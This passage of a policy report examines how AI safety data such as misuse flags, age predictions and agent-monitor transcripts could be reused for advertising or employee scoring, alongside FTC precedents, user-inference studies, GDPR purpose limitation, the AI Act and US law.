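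Publishing the figures can help the next victim only if somebody acts on them, but nobody can set a sensible threshold without them. Canada has made some progress. In April, Solomon said that the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*), though this access informs the government more than the public. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to breaking down its referrals. The most useful figures would be the number of flags, the share that reviewers escalated, and what the police found in the cases they received.

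Other legal models fall between a broad duty to warn and a duty only to publish. De Mello Barreto examines two from US law as ways to handle catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

The first requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. US law already does this for child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Leaving searches voluntary serves a constitutional purpose, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. An appeals court upheld the reporting rule because companies remain free not to search. The weakness of this approach is that a company can avoid having anything to report if it stops searching.

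Such a rule for violence would have covered Van Rootselaar's account only if the law had defined what to report more loosely than OpenAI did in 2025. That definition is hard to write. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, and software can match it against known examples, but matching can't show whether a conversation about guns is fiction, research or preparation for violence.

The second model comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report those above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. De Mello Barreto doubts that courts would accept equally broad rules for chatbots, because conversations reveal far more than bank statements. Using this model against violence would also mean keeping a great many private conversations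 to find very few attackers.

De Mello Barreto's suggested safeguards transfer better than the models themselves. Automated systems would scan only for indicators that the law had defined in advance. Companies could not send unflagged conversations in bulk, and would have to delete collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Independent boards would check for scope creep. People could sue a company that wrongly shared their data, which would partly correct the imbalance in a duty to warn.

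Scanning for fixed indicators is better suited to catching requests for pathogen designs than threats from a lone gunman, who may never type a forbidden phrase. The safeguard most relevant to scope creep is a ban on using the data for anything except preventing the harm that justified collecting it, even if the police find evidence of something else. Under this ban, if OpenAI reported a user over a suspected shooting and the conversations also mentioned buying drugs, the police could act on the suspected shooting but not on the drugs. OpenAI cannot impose that limit through its own policy, because it doesn't control what the police do with a conversation once they have it.

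## Do safety predictions about users reach advertising and other decisions?

At least one safety prediction does reach advertising. OpenAI predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18 so that it can shield them from harmful content, and it also uses this prediction to help decide who sees ads. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's misuse flags affect which ads people see, but its help page on advertising doesn't rule this out. Facebook and Twitter similarly targeted ads using phone numbers that people had given them to secure their accounts.

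### What age prediction decides

*Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 20 January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is used, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about, so the prediction depends partly on what people write.

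The age prediction can override the date of birth a user entered at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version of ChatGPT after months of using it. ChatGPT for Teens reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes extreme dieting. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies this safer version. In *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI also lists separate rules for teenagers in its web browser, health feature and video app. In the video app, adults can't start private conversations with teenagers.

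When the system moves an adult to the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate and deletes the selfie and ID within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age, but it may end up with more exact information than it had before. Verification isn't available on every account, though users can also object by email.

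OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate in the announcement or the help page, so nobody outside the company can tell how many adults the system wrongly restricts or how many children it misses.

OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. This is a good rule because it protects teenagers from advertising in a place where many of them discuss private matters, and it costs OpenAI money. OpenAI states the rule openly, so it isn't function creep in Koops's sense. A company that estimated its users' ages and still showed ads to children would deserve far more criticism.

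OpenAI's prediction of whether a user is a minor, made for safety, now helps determine how many accounts can earn advertising revenue. Suppose that 100 million accounts are on plans with ads and that 10 million of them belong to minors. A cautious threshold that identifies 90% of the minors and misclassifies 5% of the adults would remove ads from 13.5 million accounts. A laxer one that identifies 80% and misclassifies 2% would remove them from 9.8 million. Switching to the laxer threshold would add 3.7 million accounts to the advertising audience, including 1 million that belong to minors. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has set its threshold with revenue in mind, but whoever sets it now has a commercial interest in where it is set.

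The rule could also change. OpenAI says ads "are not currently shown to teens". If it introduced ads for teenagers, the label that now blocks ads could help select those users without a new classifier.

### What ChatGPT's ads use

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by late October they were available in 89 countries, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). Only people on the Free and Go plans see them. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that its system chooses ads using the context and intent of the current conversation and basic information such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. It still uses the current conversation when personalisation is off.

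Accounts differ on whether ad personalisation is on by default. Zoltan reports that it is wherever OpenAI offers it, while Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported in August that OpenAI would ask users first. The two reports may be describing different countries. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

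Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never receive chats or memories. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that advertisers can also tell OpenAI what its users bought.

OpenAI's help page addresses which user signals its ads can use and which they do not. For the signals ads do not use, OpenAI lists things that advertisers never receive, but it could still use a signal to choose ads without sharing it with advertisers. The page does not mention misuse flags, classifier scores or the safety summaries that OpenAI keeps about some users at serious risk, though its phrase "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience" is broad enough to include them. PPC Land found that the privacy policy also gave no specific signals beyond the current topic, past chats, memory and earlier ad interactions.

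This silence is not evidence that OpenAI uses safety records for advertising. Few advertisers would want to reach suspected hackers, but an unscrupulous one could profit from knowing that someone is in distress. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating that its ad system has no access to safety records.

Safety judgements also help decide which conversations OpenAI can earn ad money from. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so its software has to recognise them. In its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, OpenAI discusses this under "brand safety" and says its policy is to place ads only near chats that are safe and appropriate. It doesn't say whether the classifiers that look for misuse also judge which chats are safe for ads.

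The rule concerns where an ad appears. The help page leaves open whether a conversation about depression could influence an ad shown a week later next to a conversation about mattresses.

According to Zoltan, Meta uses conversations with its assistant, excluding topics it lists as sensitive, to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, and offers no setting to turn this targeting off. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads.

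### Phone numbers given for security

The closest precedents for using safety data in advertising are two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Both involved two-factor authentication, in which a user logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message.

The government's complaint against Facebook, as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, alleges that from November 2015 to March 2018 the company asked users for phone numbers for security features without effectively disclosing that it would also use the numbers for advertising. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC called the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy.

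The Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) explains that the FTC based that sum on about 900 million views of web pages with allegedly deceptive statements about privacy. The FTC treated each view as a breach of an order Facebook had accepted in 2012, which works out at $5.56 a view. The calculation did not include the misuse of phone numbers, which was a separate count under the general ban on deceptive practices.

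The new order, which lasts 20 years, barred Facebook from using those phone numbers for ads. It also required a privacy review of every new or changed product, an independent privacy committee on the company's board and regular checks by an outside assessor. But the advertising ban covered only numbers that Facebook had identified, through its "source tagging system", as collected before the order for security, so it did not apply to numbers if Facebook had lost track of why it held them.

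Twitter's case is closer to AI oversight because some of the data came from people whose accounts its systems had flagged. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2022) gives three reasons Twitter asked people for contact details.

| Reason Twitter gave | Counted from | Users who gave a phone number or email address |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | May 2013 | about 2 million (phone numbers only) |
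| Recovering an account after losing the password | June 2015 | about 37 million |
| Re-authentication, for example after Twitter detected suspicious activity | September 2014 | about 104 million |

Advertisers could upload lists of their customers' phone numbers and email addresses, or import lists from data brokers. Twitter matched these lists against its users' details and showed the ads to the users it found. Someone who had given Twitter a phone number to protect an account would have seen an ordinary ad, with no sign that the number had been used to target it. The practice continued until at least September 2019, and Twitter disclosed it that October.

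Nearly three quarters of these users were in the re-authentication group. Twitter had detected suspicious behaviour on their accounts, or thought that a banned user had returned, and could demand contact details before restoring full access. A detector's flag could therefore lead Twitter to collect data that it then used for advertising. Users in this group also had much less choice than people who turned on two-factor authentication, because they could lose the use of their accounts if they refused.

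Twitter paid $150 million, about $1 per affected user and about 5% of its 2019 advertising revenue. Like Facebook, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred it from using the contact details for ads and required it to notify users. Twitter also had to offer secure logins that don't need a phone number, review the privacy risks of new products before launch, and submit to outside assessments for 20 years.

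The advertising ban again covered only details that Twitter had obtained before the order. For details collected later, the order mainly barred Twitter from misleading people about how it uses their information. Both cases punished deception more than reuse itself, so a company that clearly disclosed the second use when asking for the data would be in a much stronger position.

However, a notice in the privacy policy is not enough. Twitter's policy mentioned advertising, but *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2022) argues that a disclosure buried in a long document doesn't cure a misleading statement made when a company collects the data. One count against Twitter came closer to prohibiting the reuse, because the company had joined Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring European data to the United States, and so had promised not to process data for purposes incompatible with those it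 was collected for. European data protection law also has a compatibility test.

Inferences are harder to police in this way than phone numbers. When a company asks a user for a phone number, it explains why it wants the number, and a regulator can compare that explanation with what the company did. But the company creates a user's risk score itself, often without telling the user that it exists, so there may be no specific promise for a regulator to enforce.

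### Can people consent to inferences they don't foresee?

Consent to the use of an inference means little if people don't realise that a model could make it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested this awareness in 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short comments from a synthetic dataset and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes, including age, income and occupation. Participants didn't know that each comment gave away exactly one attribute.

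Participants recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. Location was the easiest to recognise, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. Only 8% of participants got all four right, and 14% missed all four.

A second score also gave credit for ruling out attributes that a model could not infer. Participants averaged 0.58 on it, compared with 0.40 for random ratings. But answering "likely" to everything, or "unlikely" to everything, would score 0.50, so participants did only slightly better than someone could without reading the comments.

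Telling participants what the model had inferred didn't help them much either. Wang and colleagues named the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it, and 28% of the rewrites worked. With the same information, 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites did. In one comment, the writer said that people respected their driving more after they turned 30, which revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant rephrased this as giving people rides, and the model still guessed the occupation. The participants hadn't written the comments themselves, and the survey had already alerted them to privacy risks. People chatting without that warning might do worse, although they would also know more about what they had to hide.

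In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their own chat histories to a tool that drew conclusions about their identity, personality, relationships and goals. Each participant rated about twelve of these conclusions, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the conclusions themselves, and the tool picked the other half as especially sensitive.

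Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Average comfort fell to 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Participants also rated some inferences as correct but not useful for ChatGPT to know. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

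Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions for the user. The 18 participants, most of whom used chatbots daily, don't represent the public. But they rated the same inferences for all three uses, so the difference is unlikely to come from who took part. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about safety monitoring, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about a misuse flag or its reuse.

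Together the studies suggest that a general agreement at sign-up is a poor basis for reusing inferences about users. Many people would not foresee what they were agreeing to, and their agreement to one use is weak evidence that they would accept another. Consent would be more meaningful if people were shown the actual inference, told who the new recipient was, and able to refuse without losing the service.

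Safety tools can't rely on that kind of consent for their original purpose. A misuse detector that people could switch off would miss the attackers it exists to catch, and many teenagers would decline age prediction if they could. According to OpenAI's help page, adults who don't want their age predicted can complete an identity check instead, if their account has access to one. The good reasons for making such monitoring compulsory don't extend to advertising, which works well even if some people say no.

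## What does data protection law say about using these tools for a new purpose?

Under European Union law, a company can reuse data from an oversight tool only for purposes compatible with the one it stated when it collected the data, unless the people concerned consent or another law permits the reuse. An employer would almost certainly break this rule by turning transcripts of coding agents' work into staff performance scores, but would probably comply if it searched the transcripts for hijacked accounts. The United States has no general rule of this kind, so protection there depends mostly on what a company has promised and on state law.

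### From a guideline to a law

In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published non-binding privacy guidelines. Under these, an organisation should specify its purposes by the time it collects personal data, and later uses should serve those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them. The EU put a similar rule into a 1995 directive and then into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (European Union, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so American AI companies have to follow it for their European users.

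Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars it from later processing the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Breaking either requirement can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Stating a purpose

A purpose is specified if people can tell from its description which uses it covers. The main guidance is still *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that then advised on EU data protection law. It interprets the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the directive's purpose limitation rule almost unchanged. According to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), the regulators told companies to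 avoid generic descriptions such as "marketing" and "IT-security".

That advice is awkward for AI oversight because a company would be tempted to write "security" in its notice about an agent monitor. A better notice would name the danger, such as agents deleting data, leaking secrets or exceeding their instructions. An employee reading it could see that the stated purpose doesn't cover performance scores.

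The company must also state the purpose clearly, and the purpose must comply with other laws, including employment and discrimination law. Regulators have occasionally enforced these requirements. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) mentions a 2014 Dutch order against Google, in which the regulator found "the provision of the Google service" too vague to count as a purpose.

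### Turning agent transcripts into performance scores

The Article 29 Working Party (2013) pointed out that a new purpose is not automatically incompatible with the original one. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, therefore ask first whether the purpose has changed, and then whether the new one is compatible. A new technique alone does not change the purpose. A company that replaces its probes with an activation decoder and keeps looking for misbehaving agents is still pursuing its stated purpose. But Funta and Kohlenz treat training, validating and applying a model as legally separate stages, any of which may introduce a new purpose. An employer could therefore break the purpose limitation rule by training a performance classifier on old transcripts, even before using it to score anyone.

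Suppose a software company in Germany stores transcripts of its engineers' sessions with coding agents. It tells the engineers in a notice that it uses the transcripts to detect unsafe or unauthorised actions by the agents. A year later, managers use a language model to score each engineer from 1 to 100 based on the stored transcripts, and the scores will count towards pay rises.

The company could skip the compatibility test if the engineers consented, or if a law specifically permitted the reuse. Consent is unlikely to work, because under the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) it is not freely given if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and an engineer might well fear that refusing would look bad. Without valid consent or such a law, the company must weigh the five factors in Article 6(4) and anything else relevant.

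The link between the two purposes is weak, because overseeing an agent means checking what the software did, while a performance score rates a person. OpenAI found that the way people word their requests affects how agents behave, so the company could argue that the purposes overlap. But that would be a poor reason to rank engineers, even though it would be a good reason to teach them to write better instructions.

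The context in which the data was collected counts heavily against the company. The engineers cannot do their jobs without the agents, and they cannot switch off the monitor. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013) notes that the regulators' opinion includes 22 worked examples, some of them about cameras. In one, a company films its entrance for security, and the recordings show that the receptionist is often away from her desk. The regulators thought that she could not reasonably have expected the company to use the footage to check her work, which strongly suggested that this use was incompatible. The engineers are in much the same position, since the notice told them that the monitor was there to watch the agents.

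The nature of the data depends on what the engineers typed. Most of it will be code, but a session may also contain a draft request for sick leave, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. Even the code reveals a lot about the engineers, because the transcripts record every false start.

The engineers could get a smaller pay rise or, later, be dismissed. The scores might also be wrong, because an engineer who takes on the hardest bugs will probably have the longest and messiest sessions.

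Safeguards, the remaining factor, would do little here. Encryption would keep outsiders from seeing the scores, but the engineers are worried about managers, who are meant to see them. Pseudonyms would not help either, because managers need to know whose score it is to set that person's pay.

The factors have no fixed weights, but in this case they all count against the reuse, so it is almost certainly unlawful. The company could still announce that from next month it will record sessions to evaluate performance. That would be a new collection with its own purpose, so the company would need a legal basis for it, limit it to what is necessary, and comply with employment law. Purpose limitation therefore protects people better against the reuse of existing records than against future monitoring.

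### Searching the same transcripts for hijacked accounts

Now suppose the company's security team wants to use the stored sessions to find employee accounts that outsiders have taken over. When activity on an account looks unusual, the team would compare the session's time, location and commands with those of earlier sessions on the same account.

Using the monitor to detect stolen accounts would probably be compatible with its original purpose of catching unauthorised actions by agents. The purposes are close, because a stolen account is one way agents come to take such actions. Employees expect their employer to protect their accounts and usually want it to. The security team can start with times, locations and commands, and leave out most of what people wrote. A mistake usually leads to a locked account and a phone call. The company can also keep the results within the security team and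 delete them once it has settled the matter.

The recitals lend some support, since they list processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud or protect a network as a legitimate interest. This concerns whether a company may process the data at all, not whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, but it shows that lawmakers regarded such processing as normal.

The permission doesn't cover other uses of what the team finds. If an odd session turns out to be an engineer working on a private project, telling the engineer's manager would serve another purpose, and the company would have to apply the Article 6(4) test again. It would have to compare that purpose with the one for which it first collected the data, not with the search for hijacked accounts. This requirement is useful because function creep often happens in small steps. A company might move from monitoring misbehaving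 agents to looking for hijacked accounts, then careless employees and finally unproductive ones, with each purpose close to the one before.

Article 5(1)(b) treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies safeguards, such as removing names where it can. The recitals define research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development, so the company could plausibly test a better agent monitor on old transcripts. It could also count how often agents fail in each programming language. According to the recitals, however, nobody may use statistical results to support decisions about a particular person, and using average scores for a team of two would come close to doing so.

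Even when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the company has to tell people about it before the new processing starts. An EU employer that turned on Microsoft's risky-AI trigger for a new purpose would therefore have to inform its staff, although Microsoft lets administrators decide whether to do so.

### When the data are guesses about people

The GDPR's definition of profiling lists performance at work as its first example, followed by others including health, reliability and behaviour. Profiling is not illegal in itself, but the rules on purpose, legal basis and transparency apply to it.

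A monitor's guess about a person is personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his exam script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers were his personal data, and so were the examiner's comments, because they assessed him. By the same reasoning, a monitor's note that a user "seems to be preparing to resign" is personal data about that user, even if it is mistaken. The user can ask for a copy, which is one of the few ways an employee could discover that the monitor had been turned on people without help from inside the company.

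Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, as well as data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court held that this includes data from which someone could deduce such a trait. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and the authorities published these declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, and readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name, so publishing it meant processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it.

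A probe that infers a person's religion is therefore subject to Article 9 even when the inference is wrong. An employer also could not avoid the article by calling a score "absence risk" if the score revealed who was ill.

The same reading causes trouble for safety monitoring, because almost any large collection of conversations allows a reader to deduce somebody's illness or politics. If Article 9 covers the whole collection, a misuse monitor needs one of the listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. A company's own legitimate interest is not on the list. Courts could sensibly distinguish a tool that searches for sensitive traits from one that only processes them incidentally, but the Meta ruling makes that harder.

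Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Dismissing someone because of a score alone would clearly be significant. Giving a user a model that refuses more cybersecurity requests, as OpenAI does with accounts it considers higher-risk, is a more doubtful case, though it could matter a great deal to someone who tests security systems for a living.

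A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having a person sign off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A manager who always accepts the monitor's rating would be a similar case.

### Rules for workers

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where the employer uses monitoring systems.

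Germany gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a say over technical systems designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An agent monitor that stores transcripts under employees' names would almost certainly be covered, so the works council could negotiate limits on it before the employer starts using it. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts.

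A works agreement cannot authorise everything, however. One German company tested new cloud software by copying in staff data that it held partly for accounting. Its agreement with the works council allowed it to transfer some of the data, but it transferred more. In December 2024 the Court of Justice held that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general principles and that judges can fully review them. The employee who had sued later received €200 in damages. Damages that small are a weak deterrent unless many employees sue or a regulator acts.

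The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. Sentiment analysis of written text falls outside it, even when a monitor uses it to flag unhappy employees. On this reading, the ban would stop a company from inferring an employee's anger from the way they speak to a voice agent, but not from a transcript of the conversation. The GDPR would still apply to both.

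A written profile of an employee is more likely to fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, which includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Companies may use such systems but must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and employers must inform workers and their representatives beforehand. An agent monitor is not high-risk merely because employees use the agents, but it becomes high-risk if an employer repurposes it to evaluate staff. The employer then takes on the duties of the system's provider.

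The strictest rules apply to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A 2024 EU directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. These bans apply however precisely a platform states its purpose, but engineers at an ordinary company have no equivalent list of bans to protect them.

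### The Digital Omnibus and the position in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as two proposals progressing at very different speeds. The amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, while those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
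|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation and compatibility test | In force, not yet amended |
| AI Act ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for systems that evaluate workers | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Omnibus changes to the GDPR | Member states have agreed a position, but Parliament has not |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the AI amendments removed nothing already in force and added two new bans. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the postponement covers employment systems. The postponed rules include the employer's duty under the AI Act to inform workers.

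The delay could also let an employer that starts scoring its staff in 2027 avoid the duties for years. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties will apply to a private company's high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Converting an agent monitor to score staff after that deadline would probably count as a significant change, because it would give the system a new purpose.

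The GDPR proposal would change several rules discussed here. Under the Commission's text, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. A research team that stored activations without account names might then argue that the GDPR did not apply to its work, even if colleagues had the key linking the activations to accounts. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this change in October and kept the existing definition, while adding standards for pseudonymised data.

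The Commission also wants to confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. Its proposed changes to Article 5(1)(b) would treat reuse for research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, regardless of the Article 6(4) factors. The current Article 6(4) test would still apply to ordinary commercial reuse, including for performance scores. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows the changes in a marked-up copy of the law.

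Employees may lose more from a change that would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if they judged the requests abusive. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Someone who suspects that their employer has scored their agent sessions would probably also start with an access request, and the employer would have an obvious reason to call it abusive.

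The member states' governments settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has a position too, and its members have many amendments to consider. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions.

### The United States

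No federal law in the United States generally limits private companies to using personal data for the purpose for which they collected it. The FTC can punish deception, as in the Facebook and Twitter cases, so much depends on the wording of a company's privacy policy. If a company promises to use transcripts only for safety, regulators can enforce that limit. They have much weaker grounds to act if the policy reserves the right to use transcripts for "business purposes."

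California comes closest to the European rule. Its privacy law requires larger businesses to use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Its regulations also refer to people's reasonable expectations. Since 2023 the law has fully covered employees, whom most other states' general privacy laws leave out. It also counts inferences drawn to build a profile as personal information. From January 2027, employers that let software replace human judgement in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal will have to notify workers beforehand and explain the results on request.

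New York's notice law is narrower. It requires employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor their electronic communications, but it does not restrict what employers do with the results. If the software company in the earlier example were in New York and had given that notice, it could probably turn its transcripts into performance scores, as long as it did not breach a contract or violate discrimination or labour law. In California, the engineers could argue that the scores went beyond what they had reasonably expected. In Germany, they could make the same argument and also turn to a works council and a regulator that can impose fines.

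### Do stated purposes restrict anything?

Biega and Finck describe a weakness in the European rule. If any lawful purpose is acceptable once a company describes it precisely, specifying a purpose becomes "an exercise in skilled legal drafting". Regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but they would very likely accept "provide personalized video recommendations" from a streaming service doing the same thing with the same data. An employer could likewise write "agent safety, account security and evaluation of staff performance" in its first notice and never need the compatibility test.

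Other critics say purpose limitation is too restrictive. Biega and Finck cite authors who argue that companies can realise the value of large datasets only by reusing them for purposes nobody foresaw, and that the rule will have to be abandoned.

Biega and Finck reject both conclusions. They concede that specifying a purpose does little to limit how a company can use data, though it does make the company think about what it needs. They consider the requirement of compatible use a much stronger constraint. For example, a shop that collected addresses for billing cannot use them to recommend products by location. They argue that the rule is not obsolete, because many systems could work with far less data than they use now. Adding data often brings diminishing gains, and search and recommendation systems have stayed reasonably accurate in simulations even when researchers shuffled data between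 users' profiles.

The reply about compatible use is convincing for data that companies already hold, as the performance-score example shows. The evidence about using less data is harder to apply to oversight tools, because a recommendation system identifies common tastes while a misuse monitor has to detect rare events. Deleting or shuffling sessions might remove the one that shows misuse.

Biega and Finck also suggest a way for computer scientists to measure compatibility. If a shop's data on hiking gear also improve its recommendations for hiking clothes, the two purposes might count as compatible. This test would be a poor guide for oversight tools. Agent transcripts might predict engineers' performance very well, but that would show only that the transcripts are useful to managers, not that engineers expected this use.

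Expectations are also an unreliable standard. Biega and Finck worry that as intrusive practices spread, people will come to expect them, and the law will then permit more. If most employers scored their staff's prompts, for example, an engineer would struggle to argue that the scoring was unexpected.

Their most practical criticism is that outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company does what its policy says. Prompted monitors could be easier to check than most systems, because a regulator could compare the privacy notice with the monitor's plain-language instructions about what to look for. A regulator examining a probe would find only a list of weights.

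## Should the legal limit attach to the tool as well as the data?

The legal limit should attach to the tool as well as the data, though this suits some tools better than others. A trained classifier can reveal something private about anyone an operator runs it on, even if it contains no personal data. The GDPR covers the collection of personal data for training and each later use of the classifier on a person. It may not apply to the classifier between training and use, which would leave a company free to sell or publish it. A monitor that answers any question is harder to regulate this way because its weights are not specific to any one purpose.

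### A depression detector changes hands

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier illustrate the gap with an imagined study at a university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings, which researchers use to train a model that detects depression from speech. The researchers anonymise the data and ensure that the model's weights reveal nothing about any one patient. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on phone calls from applicants. On their project page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mention another possible buyer, a company whose software evaluates job interviews.

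The GDPR limits what the hospital can do with the patients' data only while the data are personal. Once they are anonymous, the original purpose no longer binds anyone, so the hospital could also give them to the insurer and let it train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

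The people harmed would be applicants who had nothing to do with the study. Each patient who agrees to take part is in effect deciding for everyone whose voice the model might later process. In heise online's interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier therefore calls consent and objection "the wrong instruments". The article also mentions a company that offers personnel departments software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices. This shows there is a market for such software, but not that the company took its model from medicine.

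In 2026 Kintsugi, a Californian start-up, closed and publicly released its voice models for detecting depression, with the request "Please use it well." According to Abramenko, Stein and Vaz's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the page that accompanies the main model, the training data came from about 35,000 people. Kintsugi withheld their recordings for privacy reasons but published the model's weights under a licence that allows any use. The page lists research, clinical decision support and continuous monitoring as intended uses but does not restrict users to them.

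Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, warns that employers or insurers could use the model without medical safeguards, but reports no case of this. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, replied that the organisations with the most to gain from misuse "face the highest barriers to actually deploying it". She has a point, since US disability law generally bars employers from medically examining applicants before offering them a job. But the law can be enforced only if somebody discovers the misuse, and the model needs only about 30 seconds of speech, which any recorded interview would provide.

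Such a tool would also make many mistakes. Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025) reports that an earlier version identified about 71% of people with depression and correctly ruled it out in about 74% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 applicants were depressed, an employer relying on it would reject about 71 of them and about 234 applicants who were not depressed.

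### From the clinic to a safety probe

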